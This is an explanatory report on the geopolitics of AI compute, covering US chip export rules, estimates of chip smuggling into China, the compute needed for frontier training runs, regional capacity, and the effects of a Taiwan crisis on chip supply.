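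The new rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 330 B200s, which would fit in five NVL72 racks. ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s from Nscale in Norway, about seven times the threshold, and Aolani planned 36,000 for ByteDance, more than a hundred times the threshold. Splitting a customer's chips between sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the sites work as one system, because BIS counts their chips together.

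Data centres that already have large Chinese customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. BIS will judge each application separately, so some of these arrangements may continue. Aolani also needs a licence for any GPUs it installs in Malaysia from now on, whoever rents them, because it isn't an American company.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ByteDance is one of the world's largest users of such software, and the same GPUs can often both run a recommender and train a language model. A cloud company would have to know a lot about its customer's work to tell which the customer was doing. The rule also covers only exports and transfers abroad, so, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use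 it from China.

The first effects have nevertheless been large. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Other buyers want more chips than the industry can make, so most of the chips for sale will probably go to American or other non-Chinese companies.

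### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved AI chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and about a third of China's. Chinese companies legally owned about 5% of world compute, so the smuggled chips would bring their share to about 8%.

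Epoch AI reached the number in two ways and combined the results. Its first method starts with public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The smuggling allegations add up to about 280,000 H100e. If half of that reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 560,000, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of 530,000 from this method. If investigators detect half, the total is 280,000. Nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its central guess of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

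Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse several people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs went to China.

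The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Journalists have found dozens of dealers, but some sold a few dozen chips a month and others thousands at a time. This method gives about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

Two earlier estimates are lower. One, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. The other, by an analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, extends the CNAS figures to 2025.

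| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| *ChinaTalk* | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than *ChinaTalk*'s in chips but 47% higher in compute, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because *ChinaTalk* started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from CNAS.

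Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. But trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons. For example, Malaysia might record a server shipped through Singapore as an export to Singapore. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, though prices suggest that many of these were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, typical of a machine with eight AI chips.

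SemiAnalysis estimates that much more smuggling has taken place than Epoch AI does, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. With cooling and other equipment included, that much power could run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. SemiAnalysis's count runs almost a year longer than Epoch AI's, which could explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis sells its supply-chain data and hasn't published all of its evidence for the figure, so Epoch AI's estimate is better for the period it covers.

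In July, Nvidia halved its list of approved buyers in Asia, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. That may reduce smuggling, but smugglers also gained a strong new incentive in 2026, because Chinese companies may soon lose much of the compute they rent abroad.

### China's own controls

China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its memory controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico then rose sharply, probably because traders were re-exporting Chinese supplies through those countries, as can also happen with chips.

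China suspended the ban in November 2025, but it still forbids sales to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). It has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The American rule on affiliates of listed companies could return in the same month. Both governments seem to be keeping these restrictions available as threats while they negotiate.

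In October 2025 China also adopted the American method of controlling goods made abroad, announcing that some would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended the rule within weeks, but enforcing it could have affected chipmaking equipment worldwide.

China's limits on Nvidia imports hurt its own AI companies first. The government is giving up compute now so that Huawei and other domestic suppliers will have more customers. It did this with the H20 in 2025 and again with the H200.

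A Chinese draft published on 16 October 2026 would add controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Once it takes effect, a Chinese company that wanted to run a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia could need a Chinese licence for the model, and the company renting out the chips could need an American licence for them.

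China may also respond to the November rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Whether controls speed up replacement

Supporters say the controls keep American companies ahead while China can't make enough chips of its own. Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, so Chinese companies can't replace most of the chips they can't buy. Black-market prices also support this view. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few buyers would pay that for chips with no warranty and some risk of fraud if they could get enough good ones from Huawei.

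Critics say that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that they may do more for Huawei and Cambricon than subsidies could. In 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument, that selling China some chips would keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. There is also evidence for the critics' view. Chinese suppliers now have more than half of their home market, and DeepSeek has made it easier to switch to Huawei's chips, which it had little reason to do while it could easily buy Nvidia's.

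The Chinese government kept most H200s out after the US approved their sale, which weakens the argument for selling more chips. If American controls alone had protected Huawei's market, the approval should have opened it up. China has subsidised chipmaking on a large scale since 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it would be trying to replace foreign chips in any case. But the controls have probably made China's AI companies much more willing to cooperate with that effort.

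The benefit of a protected market also depends on what limits production. Limits on chip sales increase demand for Huawei's chips, while limits on high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines restrict how many it can make. While Huawei can't fill its existing orders, extra demand mostly raises its prices, which gives it more money for research and new factories but few extra chips. The extra demand will increase output later, when China has more high-bandwidth memory and perhaps its own EUV machines.

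A rough calculation suggests how both sides could be right. If Nvidia's 200-fold lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese memory keeps halving every two years, it will shrink to 50-fold in 2030 and disappear around 2041. If the controls speed China up enough to halve the lead every 18 months, it would still be about 30-fold in 2030 but would disappear around 2037 or 2038, three or four years earlier.

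The controls therefore look most useful to the United States until about 2030, and any harm from China replacing foreign technology sooner would come mainly in the mid to late 2030s. People who expect the most important advances in AI within a few years have good reason to accept that trade-off. For those who expect AI to develop over several decades, the case for restricting chip sales is weaker, but the case for restricting EUV machines is still strong, because China can't buy them from anyone else and will need years to build its own.

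## Who holds the chips and who can train frontier models

Supporters of restricting chip sales assume that developers with less compute build worse models, or build them later. That is roughly right, although training one frontier model takes a small share of the world's chips. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 could each have been trained with fewer than one in 500 of those chips. American developers' main advantage is the compute they have left over for running experiments, serving customers and repeating training runs that give poor results.

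### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on the largest scale), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips may be in other countries, such as Ireland or Malaysia, so the similarity between the 71% and 72% figures is a coincidence.

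Epoch AI estimates that Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, including nearly 4 million in its own TPUs. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, half the customs figure. Most of the difference comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure excludes. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 8% on Epoch AI's central estimate. The ownership figure also counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China, so it omits chips from Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese designers. It also predates the customs estimate, which is from October 2026. The remaining gap is well within the error of either estimate.

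A third figure for China's share, about 11%, is based on electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, explains that China's share is twice as large in gigawatts as in H100e because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computation. None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly use other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each had at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies also use chips for other things.

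| Developer | H100e | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under 2 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's frontier lab | Perhaps 1 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

These five together probably had less than half of the compute then in operation. Epoch AI estimates that total at 12–16 million H100e, depending on how long buyers took to install their chips. Google gives about half of its compute to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers, image generators and biology models take up much of the rest.

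OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the chip industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it could keep doubling unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

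### How scarce chips are shared out

Money alone doesn't secure chips during a shortage. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more manufacturing capacity than they had reserved, and TSMC turned them down, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Google had not reserved enough capacity either. Analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 TPU production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because TSMC could not package more.

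TSMC also considers who the customer is when it allocates capacity. It has held capacity for Apple, which has a long record of steady orders, even though other customers would pay more. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all of its fourth Arizona fab before construction started. A new buyer today would have to wait several years or take over another customer's reservation.

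Chip designers decide what to make with the capacity they have. In March 2026, while sales of the H200 to China were held up, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from that chip to Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm orders for.

Reserving capacity years ahead takes a lot of cash or credit. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow. Even so, a case study by Epoch AI found that finance was unlikely to be Anthropic's first constraint.

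Developers that own few chips compete for cloud contracts, and high revenue helps them win. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first months of 2026. It then agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. xAI competes with Anthropic, but had decided that it would gain more from renting out the chips than from using them itself.

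*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cumulative advantage in which compute makes for better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments fund more compute. Buyers outside this cycle face higher prices. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. An H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though much faster chips had since come out.

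Buyers also need data centers with enough power to run the chips. Late in 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main constraint, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that theirs had shifted from power to chips. CNAS points out that the two shortages reinforce each other, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

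### How many chips one model takes

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. The number of chips needed is:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 operations would then take:

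10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 H100s

The world had roughly 20 million H100e in May 2026, so this run would occupy less than 0.2% of them.

| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 | 0.8% |
| 10^27 | 322,000 | 1.6% |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run using more than 10^26 operations.

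Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include training after the initial phase. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be exceptions that exceeded 10^26. The IT之家 article also reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their totals may be higher.

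The largest public estimates are several times higher. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so a larger run could easily have gone unnoticed. Even a run of 10^27 operations would need only slightly more chips than Colossus 1 has, and many companies and governments could assemble enough chips for a run of 10^26.

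### What developers do with the rest

The 10^26 run would cost about $175 million at an illustrative H100 rental price of $2.50 an hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and other infrastructure between July and September 2026. The run would cost less than 2% of that.

Much of the remainder goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of released models were a small part of the $5 billion. Most of the rest went to testing ideas, including many that failed.

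Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how such experiments turn into better algorithms:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer with a tenth of its rival's research compute and the same amount of labour, including work done by AI, would progress about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45). To keep up, it would need 6.6 times its rival's labour. The exponents are informed guesses, and the formula may understate the disadvantage if some ideas can only be tested at large scale.

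The formula also affects estimates of how much AI itself has contributed to recent progress. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the research compute that Anthropic added at the same time. *My picture of the present in AI*, another essay, offers a guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress. If both are about right, a shortage of chips slows the field mainly by delaying experiments.

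Reinforcement learning also takes compute. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's index of general capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4.5 was better than either at predicting text but scores only 137. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and each one has to be built and tested.

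Running a model for customers can soon use more compute than training it did. Training a model with *N* active parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and running it takes about 2*N* for each input or output token, so the totals are equal after 3*D* tokens of use. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion tokens, which 100 million people using 20,000 tokens a day each would reach in 45 days. Measured in chip time, the totals would be equal sooner, because chips usually run further below their rated speed when generating text than when training.

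Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Developers can respond by raising prices, limiting use, serving a weaker model or taking chips away from research. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in 2026.

There is little evidence on how laboratories divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and research led by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish a full breakdown every two weeks. In their sample disclosure, which uses made-up numbers, 64% of compute goes to improving capabilities, about 21% goes to customers and 7% sits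 idle. The sample's research share is close to the roughly 70% that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024.

Spare compute also makes it easier to recover from a failed training run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough compute for about 50 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each, if it had stopped all other work. A company with 40,000 H100s would need all of them for more than two months to complete one such run. If the run went wrong, as DeepSeek's did on Huawei's chips, the company would lose that time.

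### Why China's models are only months behind

China is a good test of how much compute matters, because its developers have far less of it than American ones. They still make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but their best models remain some months behind the American frontier. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

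DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows that a strong model can be trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 6*ND* rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26. This estimate excludes earlier experiments.

Better algorithms let a developer with fewer chips reach the same level later. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *k* each year, a developer with *c* times less compute will be behind by:

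lag in years = ln *c* ÷ ln *k*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that *k* is about 6.

| Compute for training | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times less | 7 months |
| 10 times less | 15 months |
| 30 times less | 23 months |

By this formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to having about a third as much compute. Chinese developers have probably had even less than that, so something else must be shortening their lag.

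Part of the answer may be that American training runs are smaller than people assumed, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests. Chinese developers are also good at algorithms and can read what other laboratories publish. They have access to more compute than official chip sales imply. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, and ByteDance and others have rented a lot of it abroad.

The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought also add little to China's compute measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving users. Companies that serve users with H20s can use more of their other chips for training.

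Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. So distillation can't replace pretraining. It is more useful afterwards, when worked examples of good reasoning or coding can save a developer much of the trial and error that the original laboratory went through. But a developer that relies on distillation needs someone else's model to copy, so distillation alone won't put it ahead.

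Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its technical paper on V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put huge amounts into next-generation research. Companies that want export controls relaxed have a reason to complain, but the V3.2 paper is more convincing because it admits a specific weakness.

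Comparisons of released models understate the American lead. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was using an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points in the five months since Fable 5. At that pace, the internal model was three or four months ahead of anything an outsider could use or distil. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they tend to publish quickly and have less compute to build them.

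The chip shortage seems to have put China several months behind at the frontier and left it with a smaller share of the world's paying users than it would otherwise have. It has not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models, and stricter limits on sales probably wouldn't either. The lag could well grow in 2027, because the November rental rule threatens Chinese developers' access to the chips they use abroad. Losing that access would hurt experiments and reinforcement learning before it hurt any single training run.

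### What everyone else could train

The 10^26 run takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so dividing that by the size of a fleet gives roughly how many days its owner would need. The table assumes that all the chips work on one model at 40% of their rated speed, which is optimistic for fleets spread over many sites and for Huawei's chips.

| Fleet | H100e | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 2 days |
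| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 10 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 | 5 weeks |
| India's public GPU programme, as promised | 58,000 at most | 7 weeks |
| First phase of Humain's Nvidia site, Saudi Arabia | about 41,000 | 10 weeks |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | about 24,000 | 4 months |
| Chips lent to Sarvam, India | 4,096 | 23 months |
| Chips used for Mistral Large 3, France | 3,000 | 32 months |

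Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, which would be roughly a million H100e. That is enough for dozens of large training runs, but American cloud companies own much of it and rent it to many customers. Mistral, the leading European developer, trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. In 90 days those chips could do about 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times as many as it took to train DeepSeek's V3. With that many chips, Mistral can train good models but can't run many large experiments at the same time. Epoch AI lists Mistral as the user of a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, which would hold about 500,000 chips in its first phase, due around 2028. Europe's problem would then be finding enough customers to pay for them.

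On paper, India's public programme has enough chips for a frontier training run, but it divides them among many start-ups and universities. It lent 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, an Indian start-up, for six months. Running continuously, they could do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a capable model in Indian languages. Reliance's planned gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar would have nearly 20 times as much compute as the whole public programme. Whether Indian developers get much of it will depend on what foreign companies offer to pay.

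The Gulf states have fewer researchers than Europe or India, but more money and electricity per researcher. The 18,000 Nvidia GPUs in the first phase of the Saudi company Humain's project could finish the 10^26 run in about ten weeks. The United Arab Emirates plans a far bigger campus, at five gigawatts, but the Emirati company G42 is building it with American companies that will operate it. The Emirates could probably keep enough computing capacity to train a frontier model of their own. Hiring people to design it would be harder, and they would need the US government's continued approval for new chips.

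Plans of this size still wouldn't change the overall distribution much. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031, with these shares:

| Region | Share in 2031 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | about 255 |
| China | 15% | about 55 |
| Rest of the world | 11% | about 40 |
| Europe | Slightly above 5% | about 20 |

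The largest projects announced so far in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to about 24 gigawatts, and the forecast for the rest of the world requires more projects than these. The forecast for Europe assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. China's share is the hardest to judge, and the Federal Reserve leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little is public. If Chinese chips still need about twice as much power for the same arithmetic in 2031, 15% of the gigawatts would provide only 6 or 7% of the compute.

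Universities have the least compute. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute. CNAS calculates that hyperscalers planned to spend about $690 billion, 23,000 times as much. At $2.50 an hour, the programme's entire budget would buy 12 million H100-hours, about a sixth of what one 10^26 FLOP training run needs. Europe's public supercomputers are larger. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could complete the run in four months if it were used for nothing else.

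Marciniak argues that researchers without industrial amounts of compute can't reproduce or challenge what companies say about frontier models. Open-weight models partly make up for this, because a university can examine and adapt one with a few dozen chips, but it can't repeat the training to find out which choices made the model good. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

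## What a Taiwan crisis would do to AI

Nearly every AI developer outside China gets its new chips from factories in Taiwan. If those factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI services would continue and companies could still train new models. The main loss would be growth in computing capacity. The size of that loss would depend on how long production stopped, which could be days after an earthquake, months in a blockade or years after an invasion.

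### Four kinds of crisis

| Crisis | What could stop production | When production could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Power cuts, misaligned machines, ruined wafers | Days or weeks, or longer after serious damage to a major site |
| Blockade | Lack of imported fuel, chemicals and parts | Months after the blockade ended, if the fabs were intact |
| Invasion | Damage, power cuts, absent staff, loss of foreign support | Years, or never at the most advanced fabs |
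| Political settlement | Foreign restrictions on the fabs' new rulers | Production might never stop |

TSMC has recovered quickly from recent earthquakes. After Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. A weaker one near Tainan in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. A very large earthquake directly under Hsinchu or Tainan could do far more damage, but ASML and other suppliers would send engineers and spare parts at once. They might be unable or unwilling to do that in the other three cases.

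A blockade would stop deliveries first. It could also cut off Taiwan's fuel, nearly all of which is imported. Natural gas generates almost half of the island's electricity, and Taiwan stores only about eleven days' supply. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting power to other users, since TSMC uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity. But it could not replace imported chemicals and machine parts this way.

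Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories around the world to run out within weeks of a full blockade of Taiwan. If the fabs stood idle during the blockade, they could need months to resume exports after it ended. Part of that delay is unavoidable because a leading-edge wafer takes three or four months to process.

China might instead inspect ships and aircraft selectively, calling it a customs measure. Chips are light enough to leave by air, so if China stopped only ships, the fabs could keep delivering until their supplies ran short.

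An invasion would add physical damage. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, and attackers could cut power, water and undersea cables. Engineers might also stay at home or flee.

If Taiwan accepted some form of rule from Beijing without a war, its fabs could keep working. But Bloomberg Economics points out that the United States might extend its export controls to the island. TSMC would then have trouble buying new machines. China could also tell TSMC to serve Chinese customers first. American developers might lose much of their chip supply even if no fab closed.

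### Why a captured fab would not run for long

TSMC's fabs need EUV machines from the Netherlands, light-sensitive chemicals from Japan, and software and other equipment from the United States. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that if TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would be a reason to invade, because China could seize them and jump straight to the leading edge.

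Some of these could disappear on the first day. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists many other ways production could end. Taiwan's government, TSMC's employees or the United States might sabotage the fabs, or the staff might refuse to work. Chinese engineers who didn't know TSMC's exact processes would then probably get too few working chips to make production worthwhile.

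Even with a willing staff, the fabs' output would fall. The light-sensitive chemicals deteriorate in storage, so a fab can't keep several years' supply. Machines also break. If 5% of a fab's working EUV machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, 54% would be left after a year and 29% after two. A fab can produce only as much as its scarcest type of machine allows, so output could fall sooner if another type failed faster.

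China could still strip some machines for parts to keep others going, and its engineers could study the EUV machines. TSMC's older lines might last much longer, because Chinese companies already run similar DUV machines and make many of the supplies. A captured TSMC would therefore be more useful for making car chips or helping China's own EUV programme than for making leading AI chips.

### The cost to national economies

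In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled five possible paths for Taiwan over the next five years. Two were the status quo and a lasting peace. The table shows its estimates of how the other three would affect GDP in their first year.

| Scenario | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
| Full blockade | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
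| Higher tension | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

Bloomberg Economics considers higher tension the most likely of the five scenarios, and war and a full blockade unlikely for now. Its model combines lost chips, lost trade and a fall in financial markets. The main assumption is that industries cut production in line with their supply of chips. In the blockade scenario, makers of smartphones and other advanced electronics lose 60% of their output, while carmakers and others that use older chips lose 30%.

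Stockpiles would make the real losses smaller. But a product that lacks a single irreplaceable chip can't be finished, and if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. In the model, both the war and the blockade also last a year, although Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner and a war to last perhaps a few months. A year is less of an exaggeration for chips than it seems, since the fabs would not recover until well after the fighting stopped.

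The model probably understates the harm to AI because it removes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, while Taiwan makes around 90% of the leading AI chips. Bloomberg Economics also says that a collapse in AI investment could make American losses larger than its estimate.

China does worse than the United States in every row of the table. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in October 2026, estimating that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the Chinese and American supply chains. Models of this kind are usually built on the assumption that industries can't quickly change what they buy. Epoch's estimate is close to the ratio in Bloomberg's blockade scenario, where the loss of chips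 causes most of the damage and China loses 2.8 times as much of its GDP as the United States. China is probably more exposed because it builds far more of the world's phones, computers and machinery.

A Taiwan crisis would cut Nvidia's AI chip production more than China's, because Huawei already manages without TSMC. If Nvidia had a tenth of its usual supply, it would produce about 2.3 million H100e a year instead of 23 million. Chinese suppliers would still make about 770,000 instead of 1.1 million if they lost 30%, the chip shortage that Bloomberg Economics assumes for Chinese industry in a war. Nvidia would then produce about 3 times as much new compute as Chinese suppliers, down from about 20 times, though the United States would still have most of the chips already installed.

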